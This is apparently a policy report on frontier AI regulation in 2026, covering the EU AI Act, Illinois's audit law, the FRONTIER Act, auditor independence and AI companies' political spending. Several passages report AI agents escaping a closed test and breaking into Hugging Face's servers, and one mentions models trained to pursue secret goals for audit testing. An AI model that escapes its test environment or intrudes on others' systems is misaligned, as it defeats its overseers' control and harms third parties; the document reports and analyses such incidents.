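The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. A separate exemption covers models built and used solely for scientific research. Some lawyers conclude that the summer's break-ins fall outside the law. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the case for this view is strongest for OpenAI, whose own report found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

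A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This is a sensible policy, but it fits the Act's wording poorly. A company normally puts a model on the market by supplying it to customers, and a model that breaks into another company's servers has not been supplied to that company. The exemption for testing excludes tests "in real world conditions", but the Act defines these as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so an escape from a closed test doesn't obviously qualify.

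Another approach, according to Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the break-ins as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks from development as well as use, and signatories of the Code promise to do so throughout a model's life. This approach would work best for a model that the company already sells or is preparing to sell. The duty less clearly covers a model the company never meant to release.

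Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act can also cover some of those models. The Act applies to AI systems that a developer supplies "for own use in the Union", which could include a system that only its own staff use. Pistillo would exempt tests done before a system is supplied for use, and systems built solely for scientific research. He works for Apollo Research, which might get more work if the Act covered more models, but he sets out objections to his reading and calls the question open.

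Suppose a company tests a model in February, lets its engineers in Paris use it for ordinary programming in March, and starts selling it in June. On the narrowest reading, the company has no duties under the Act until June, and would have none if it never sold the model. On Pistillo's reading, the Act applies from March. On the Commission official's, it could apply in February if the model escaped and did damage in Europe.

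The answer also affects external evaluation, because the Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. A developer that uses its most capable model only for its own research might therefore never have to let an outside evaluator test it.

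## How did several AI companies come to back mandatory audits in 2026?

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the first American state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Legislators in California and New York had dropped similar clauses from their bills in 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill with the audit requirement in it, and in September OpenAI also backed a federal audit requirement.

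### An audit under the Illinois law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

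The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on what the auditor finds. The auditor must have experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the Act. But to protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read material on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who found a worrying line in a test log might then have to describe it from memory.

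The auditor checks the developer's conduct against the Act and its own safety framework. The Act requires a framework that covers ten subjects, including the security of model weights and the risks from models that only the developer's staff use. The developer must also follow it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside biologist will review each new model before release, but it releases one in March and gets the review in May. The auditor would report the deviation, explain how it happened and recommend ways to prevent another.

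The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority. It doesn't have to check whether the developer reported safety incidents on time or protected whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections of the Act.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer can make the same redactions in their copy. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General demand the unredacted report.

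A developer that skips its audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. Fines this small won't deter much, and a bad audit report doesn't block a release, so the audits will matter mainly if customers, investors and courts pay attention to them.

### Following a framework and having a good one

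An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer keeps its promises, but not whether the promises are good enough. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, says a company could take every step it promised and still release a dangerous model. He calls the law a huge step forward but wants outsiders to judge whether a model is ready for release (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

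Suppose two developers test their models with the same 200 questions about making pathogens. One promises not to release a model that answers 100 or more correctly, and its model answers 90. The other sets its limit at 20, and releases a model that answers 25. The first developer passes its audit and the second fails, although the second has the safer model.

This gives developers a reason to promise little or to be vague. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that some existing frameworks contain statements that a company cannot break, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The audit clause that California's legislators deleted from SB 53 would have required auditors to report such passages. The Illinois Act has no explicit rule like this. A developer can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and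 a justification within 30 days.

There is still a good case for starting with compliance. Experts disagree about how safe a frontier model needs to be, so an auditor would have no agreed standard for judging adequacy. A compliance audit can at least catch a company that announces strict rules and ignores them.

### Support and opposition in Illinois

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state Senate committee in April that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety. But she also said Illinois, California and New York could help by developing matching laws that could become a national standard in practice. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Anthropic sent representatives to the signing.

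Trade groups opposed the bill. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress argued that it was too early to require audits because there were no certified auditors and no settled methods or safety standards. TechNet's representative objected in May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

TechNet's complaint is weaker because auditors check whether a company ran the tests it promised, rather than whether its model is safe enough. This takes much less judgement, though auditors must still decide which deviations are serious. Auditors are scarce, but as with SB 53, a requirement should help create a market for them, and the industry has about 18 months between the signing and the first audits.

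The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. It became law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

Other states are trying to fix the shortage of qualified auditors. California enacted two laws in 2026, according to Transparency Coalition. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

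### The Illinois liability shield

While OpenAI was supporting audits in Illinois, it was also supporting SB 3444, a bill there that would protect developers from liability if their models caused critical harm. Fortune (2026) describes critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It includes cases in which a model helps someone make or use a biological or nuclear weapon. *WIRED* first reported OpenAI's support for the bill.

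According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), a developer would qualify for the protection only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. That would still protect a developer that was merely careless. If a company forgot to run a safety test and its model then helped to kill 200 people, the victims' families might have to prove that the company had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. In an ordinary negligence case, they would need to show only that a reasonable company would have run the test.

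Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Its representative Cesar Fernandez said that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was consistent with its position in 2024, when it asked California to rely on liability if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

The two companies therefore agreed about audits but disagreed about what should happen when precautions fail. OpenAI's positions are consistent, because a company can reasonably prefer a predictable yearly inspection to a small chance of an enormous court judgment. For the public, though, an audit that covers only the company's own promises is a poor replacement for liability.

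### Federal proposals, June to September

Federal action began with President Trump's order of 2 June on early government access to new models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent response to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. On 4 August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had attended a meeting in Washington to review a draft of the resulting voluntary scheme, and that the White House did not plan to publish the draft. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Trump a coalition letter urging him to release it.

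In the same week as the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft framework as a public alternative. The Illinois legislature had recently passed SB 315, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks the timing was probably no coincidence, since the draft built on the Illinois audit requirement. The resulting FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when it went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

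The bill has two levels of outside checking. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check that they followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois, but the government would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

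| | SB 315 audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years |
| Main question | Did the developer obey the law's framework rules and its own framework? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the developer's precautions good enough? |
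| Who hires the outsider | Developer | Developer | Developer, from a list of licensed organisations |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing would escape all three checks, however dangerous its models were.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is a real standard, but it could allow a lot of risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will do $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes, even if the people at risk would get few of the benefits.

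A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Fines for defying a suspension order could reach $10 million a day. The bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of such requirements.

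OpenAI moved towards the bill in September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 September that the company wanted national rules on testing, independent assessment, incident reports and evaluation before release. OpenAI had also just backed California legislation on accrediting verification organisations, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (Diario Libre, 2026).

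Chris Lehane then told lawmakers that OpenAI could support the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent verification. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported this on 15 September as the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind. OpenAI had endorsed only parts of the bill. Diario Libre, relaying a POLITICO report, identifies the verification clause as the part it supported. That clause is more demanding than an Illinois audit because the verifier would judge whether precautions were adequate.

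### Promises and deadlines

In the same month, Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, according to thezvi. An evaluator with an employee's access could watch decisions as people made them, which went beyond an audit, but the promises were weaker than a mandatory audit because the companies could change the terms or end the arrangement.

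The White House accord followed on 29 September. It calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't set a testing method or appoint a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of its measures eventually becoming law, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

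Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. The consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio are also working with Anthropic as evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on narrower terms. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented these agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

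The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They must also announce by then how they will put their internal controls in place.

The minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. They will therefore hire auditors before deciding what the auditors should check. An auditor could use the extra month to object to standards that are too weak or too vague to test, but a company can also choose an auditor who seems unlikely to object.

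### What each company accepts

Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the main policy statements of five companies.

| Company | Outside audits | Control over releases | State and federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed rules for independence, including random assignment of assessors | A new agency that could block dangerous models | Opposes preemption unless federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal |
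| OpenAI | Every state law should require them | A stronger federal testing centre; silent on whether it could stop a release | State laws as a bridge to a national standard |
| Google | Annual audits by established firms, at first of whether a company followed its own process | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | No explicit position on preemption |
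| Microsoft | Outside testing as part of licensing | Licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them | Criticises the current patchwork of rules |
| Meta | Not mentioned | Rejects review before release, but offers officials partly trained models and technical staff | Not compared |

Google's proposal resembles the Illinois audit, with three added procedural protections for the companies. Its preference for established audit firms would help with the shortage of auditors, but these firms may know more about checking paperwork than about testing models. They may also have other business with the companies they audit.

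Most of Microsoft's position, which looks the strictest, comes from a paper published in 2023. The company has not signed the accord. Supporting a licence in a policy paper commits the company to very little unless it also supports a bill that would create one.

Meta accepted an external auditor by signing the accord, although the policy statement in the comparison doesn't mention audits. In that statement, Mark Zuckerberg argued that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month". An annual compliance audit doesn't have to delay releases, so Meta could consistently accept one and still oppose review before release. But its signature is evidence only that it will accept a voluntary audit.

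### Why the companies moved

OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315 while it was before the legislature in the spring. OpenAI's agents didn't break into Hugging Face until July, so that accident can't explain the companies' support. They may have been worried by what their newest models could do. The bill's House sponsor cited Anthropic's hacking model Mythos as one example of why a law was needed.

The break-ins better explain the promises made in September, because a company whose model has just escaped from a test can't easily ask the public to trust its own safety checks. Boise State Public Radio reports that Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own and that the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry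 into AI laboratories.

Public alarm had other causes too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Amodei called for slower development after researchers had left his company and voiced fears about existential threats. Alarm and accidents came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed to the companies' support for audits. If alarm was the main cause, the companies will probably lose interest in audits, especially voluntary ones, as news coverage declines.

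Rivalry clearly influenced the timing. Altman promised embedded evaluators within days of Amodei's promise. When one developer lets outsiders in, customers and journalists ask why its rival doesn't. But a company competing for a good reputation only has to look as open as its rivals, and OpenAI's November agreements gave outsiders less than Altman had promised.

The hope of a single federal standard explains OpenAI's behaviour well. The company has called its strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws should lead to a national one. Morrison Foerster points out that developers can meet their Illinois duties by following a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits, a condition absent from the California and New York laws. A developer that has to pay for audits from 2028 anyway loses little by accepting them nationally, and the FRONTIER Act would protect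 it from new state rules.

This explanation has limits, because the verification that OpenAI endorsed goes further than the Illinois audit. A violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million instead of $1 million. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is strong, so a desire for uniform rules doesn't seem to be its main motive.

Companies may also prefer audits to stronger kinds of oversight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model will add $300 million a month to a developer's sales and that an annual audit costs $20 million. Waiting two months for a licensing authority to approve the model would cost the developer $600 million in lost sales, and being liable for a 1% chance of $50 billion in damages would cost it $500 million on average. Even a developer that cared only about profit would accept the audit if that made licensing or liability rules less likely.

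OpenAI's support for SB 3444 and Google's wish to let developers certify their own models fit this pattern. Anthropic's positions don't, since the company opposed the shield and wants an agency that can block releases. Anthropic might still expect strict rules to hurt its rivals more than itself, but that would be a different motive from wanting weak rules.

Audits were also becoming a smaller concession. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year, so the company knew roughly what an outside review involved. For both Anthropic and OpenAI, the Illinois law mostly adds a duty to continue something similar every year and publish the results, with a small fine for refusing. A company gives up more by supporting the requirement if it has little experience of outside review, or if it releases open models that it can't withdraw after a bad report.

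### Auditors paid by their clients

Illinois bars a developer from offering an auditor a bonus for a clean report, but not from replacing an auditor that writes a harsh one. If the fee is $5 million a year, an auditor that hopes to keep the client for ten years could lose $45 million in future fees by writing a harsh first report.

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Plants in the comparison group kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

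For the other plants, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they had other people repeat some of the measurements to catch false reports;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if pollution levels followed a bell curve.

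The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment or central payment would work alone. Audits of frontier AI developers are also harder to verify than audits of smokestack emissions. In Gujarat, someone could measure the emissions again to check whether the auditor had lied. If an auditor concludes that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and none happens for three years, the auditor may have been right or just lucky.

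Compliance audits are closer to the Gujarat case because a second auditor could check the same logs to see whether the company had run the tests it promised. A regulator could arrange these second checks for a random sample of each auditor's findings. To check auditors who test models, it could ask another team to plant a hidden flaw in a model and see whether the auditor found it, as researchers at Anthropic have done with models trained to pursue secret goals.

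Illinois requires none of the four changes. Of the five companies that Pielemeier and colleagues compared, Anthropic has made the most detailed proposals on independence, including random assignment. The FRONTIER Act would still let developers choose their verifiers, but the government would license the verifiers, set rules on their funding and conflicts of interest, and receive a yearly report on their independence from Congress's audit office. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had checked had inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had not followed its recommendations.

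That rule gives verifiers a reason to be strict, though it could also lead them to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves. The rule will work only if officials are willing to revoke licences. With few verifiers, revoking one licence could leave a developer with nobody to hire, which makes officials less likely to do it.

The voluntary arrangements depend more on trust. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it may want to protect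 a partnership that could be worth far more than the evaluation fee.

METR avoids this problem by taking no money from developers, and Anthropic is discussing trials with other non-profits that would use their own funds. But the amount of work is growing, and someone must pay for it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a workable business model. A compulsory levy on developers could serve the same purpose as Gujarat's central fund.

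Even with secure funding, an auditor needs employees who are willing to talk. According to Boise State Public Radio, if someone at OpenAI who isn't on the approved list contacts an assessor from Apollo Research, the assessor must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with them. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes his account.

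## What do AI companies spend on politics, and what do they ask for?

AI companies pay their own lobbyists and belong to trade groups that lobby for them. Companies, executives and investors also pay for election advertising and for campaigns to influence public opinion. US law requires more disclosure for some of this spending than for the rest. For example, OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying is public, but some of the donors behind advertisements for candidates who want stricter AI laws are anonymous.

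### Lobbying

The table shows what six companies spent on federal lobbying in 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 | 5.3 | Usually over 3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 | At least 2 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The figures for the first half of the year come from two analyses by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics: *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence* (2026) and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Meta's third-quarter figure is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and those for Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI are from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y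 Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). For Alphabet and Microsoft, the last column shows what they normally spend, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

Meta spent about $19 million in nine months, more than three times as much as Anthropic and five times as much as OpenAI. But Anthropic's spending is growing much faster. It rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.1 million in the third quarter of 2026. This is still very little for the company, which takes in that much revenue about every 16 minutes at its latest quarterly rate.

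POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI at $7.5 million, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use one from lobbying law. That makes Nvidia's spending hard to compare with the others', but it doesn't explain why there are two different totals for the same three companies.

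Companies must report which subjects they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each. Anthropic listed chip exports, children's online safety and a bill to make data centre developers pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI listed copyright, oversight of AI safety, and protection from antitrust law for companies that share information with competitors. Meta also has a large social media business to defend, and Issue One alleges that Meta tried to add immunity from child safety lawsuits to a Senate bill. Meta's $19 million therefore can't be attributed to AI oversight alone.

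Trade groups report much smaller sums. TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter and NetChoice spent $60,000. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to TechNet, according to SOMO's *The United States*. The groups don't have to publish each member's dues, so outsiders can't work out how much of TechNet's lobbying OpenAI or Google paid for.

The federal figures also leave out lobbying in the states, where legislators have passed most of the laws on AI developers. In May 2026, for example, the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

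### The two main election networks

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs specialise in AI. Both networks support candidates from both parties and mostly avoid mentioning AI in their advertisements.

Leading the Future, a super PAC started in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reports $100 million linked to a large venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI. That total probably includes those two gifts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million.

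OpenAI says it is independent of the network, but the Los Angeles Times cites reports that the company's head of global policy helped conceive it. The network's aims also differ from OpenAI's public position. The company has asked for mandatory testing and independent assessment, which are hard to describe as light regulation. Brockman may disagree with his company, or he may want a single national standard enough to accept strict rules.

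Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit in the same network.

Meta funds its own super PACs. In 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project to support state candidates from both parties, and another committee for California. At the time, it complained about inconsistent state rules. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

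| Money | Who gave it | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| About $100 million to Leading the Future | Investors linked to Andreessen Horowitz | Elections |
| $25 million to Leading the Future | Greg and Anna Brockman | Elections |
| $1 million to Public First | Dario Amodei | Elections |
| $40 million to Public First Action | Anthropic | Public education and policy work |
| $65 million planned for Meta's committees | Meta | State elections |

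Some of the developers' employees have also made political donations. Dream NYC, a super PAC that spent more than $1.7 million supporting one candidate in New York, got most of its money from two people who work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

### Can Anthropic's money influence elections?

Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its two $20 million gifts can be used to influence the election of any candidate. Press reports often say the company backs Public First's election campaigns. Both accounts can be right, because Public First includes more than one kind of organisation.

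The super PACs tied to Public First Action exist to influence elections, and they have to name their donors. Public First Action itself is a non-profit that can lobby and advertise about issues. It can also spend some money on elections as long as that isn't its main activity, and it usually doesn't have to name its donors. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC may list only the non-profit as the source. Anthropic's condition is meant to keep its gifts from being spent on elections, including through super PACs.

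The gifts could still help fund election advertising indirectly. Suppose Public First Action had planned to spend $10 million of other donors' money on educating the public about AI. If Anthropic pays for that work instead, the group can spend the $10 million on election advertising. But if the group had planned no educational work, Anthropic's gift frees no money for advertising. Outsiders would need detailed accounts to know which case is closer to the truth.

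Education is also hard to separate from campaigning. An advertisement that explains why a state needs an AI safety law could help the legislator who wrote the law, even if the advertisement never mentions the election.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million promoting candidates in 2026, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). If Anthropic's condition held and all of this was election spending, at least $62 million came from donors other than Anthropic and Amodei. Some of those donors are anonymous. Voters therefore know less about who funded the Public First network, which wants AI companies to be more transparent, than about who funded Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation.

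### What preemption would do

Leading the Future's main demand is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's argument that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China.

The broadest proposal to block state AI laws failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill the House had passed. Minkin (2025) of Issue One found that eight large technology companies had spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of that year. Not all of that was for the ban, but the vote shows that companies with hundreds of lobbyists can lose by a wide margin on something they want.

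President Trump then tried to achieve some of the same aims without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States with laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose some federal broadband money. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has since argued.

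xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law had lost many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators might have rewritten the law without them.

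In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement claiming that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

The House proposals of 2026 are narrower than the failed ban. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. Congress could extend that period. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains how the package would affect existing state laws.

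| State rules | What would happen to them |
|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier safety | Federal rules would take over |
| California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data | Overridden |
| Parts of California's SB 942, on marking AI-generated content | Overridden |
| Rules on how people and businesses use AI | Kept |
| General laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights | Kept |

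In return, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about their most powerful models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside audits. A developer in Texas would have duties that Texas law might never have imposed. But Californians would lose the training data summaries, which cover matters such as copyright as well as safety.

The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal law a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that she had released only a summary of the new text.

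Suppose Congress gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and Illinois later wants reports within 24. Under the original bill, Illinois would probably have to accept 72 hours. If the federal rule were only a floor, Illinois could require 24 hours, but no state could allow a week. A floor gives the public more protection but gives companies much less of the uniformity they asked for.

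*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

### Arguments over a national standard

The companies disagree about preemption. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI thinks only the federal government should regulate AI, although the company backed the Illinois law. Anthropic would accept preemption only by a strong federal law. Microsoft has criticised the mix of state rules. Google takes no explicit position in its main policy statement, though its trade groups do. Meta has complained about inconsistent state rules, which suggests it wants a national standard, and xAI has challenged a state law in court.

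Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, says the industry wants consistent rules more than preemption for its own sake. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of laws that require a website to check users' ages but restrict the personal data it could use to check them. He also warns that small businesses might withdraw from some states because they can't afford to comply. These are real problems, but they support national rules on websites more than they support overriding safety laws that apply only to the largest AI developers.

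CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, which is the point in dispute.

The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Lobbyists who cite the 1,134 figure are including many proposed rules that companies will never have to follow.

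Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders, but he wants states to keep control over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He objects to a three-year freeze on state rules because AI changes so quickly. A shorter freeze, or one that ended automatically after a serious accident, would meet part of his objection while still giving companies some stability.

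### How the funded candidates did

The most expensive fight was over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, came second in the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

Bores, the candidate Leading the Future opposed, lost, but his defeat does not show that voters rejected AI regulation. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for the support he had received in an earlier election from a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster. Even if those advertisements caused his defeat, they may have done so without changing anyone's views on AI.

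According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won in November, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Two races involving Leading the Future had not yet been called.

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence that its spending worked, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who are certain to win and eight who each have an even chance should expect about 44 winners out of 48, even if its advertisements change no votes.

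Its largest spending on a close general election race went to a losing candidate. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) points out that Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

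Public First's winning candidates include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California (SB 1047 and SB 53) and Colorado. But Democrats won large majorities in both chambers, and many of the network's Democratic candidates would probably have benefited from that even without its support. Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost.

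Money may matter more in primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose and many candidates are little known. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana after a super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. He blamed the money, but he lost by 30 points, and a group that wants to look effective has good reason to back a candidate who is already far ahead.

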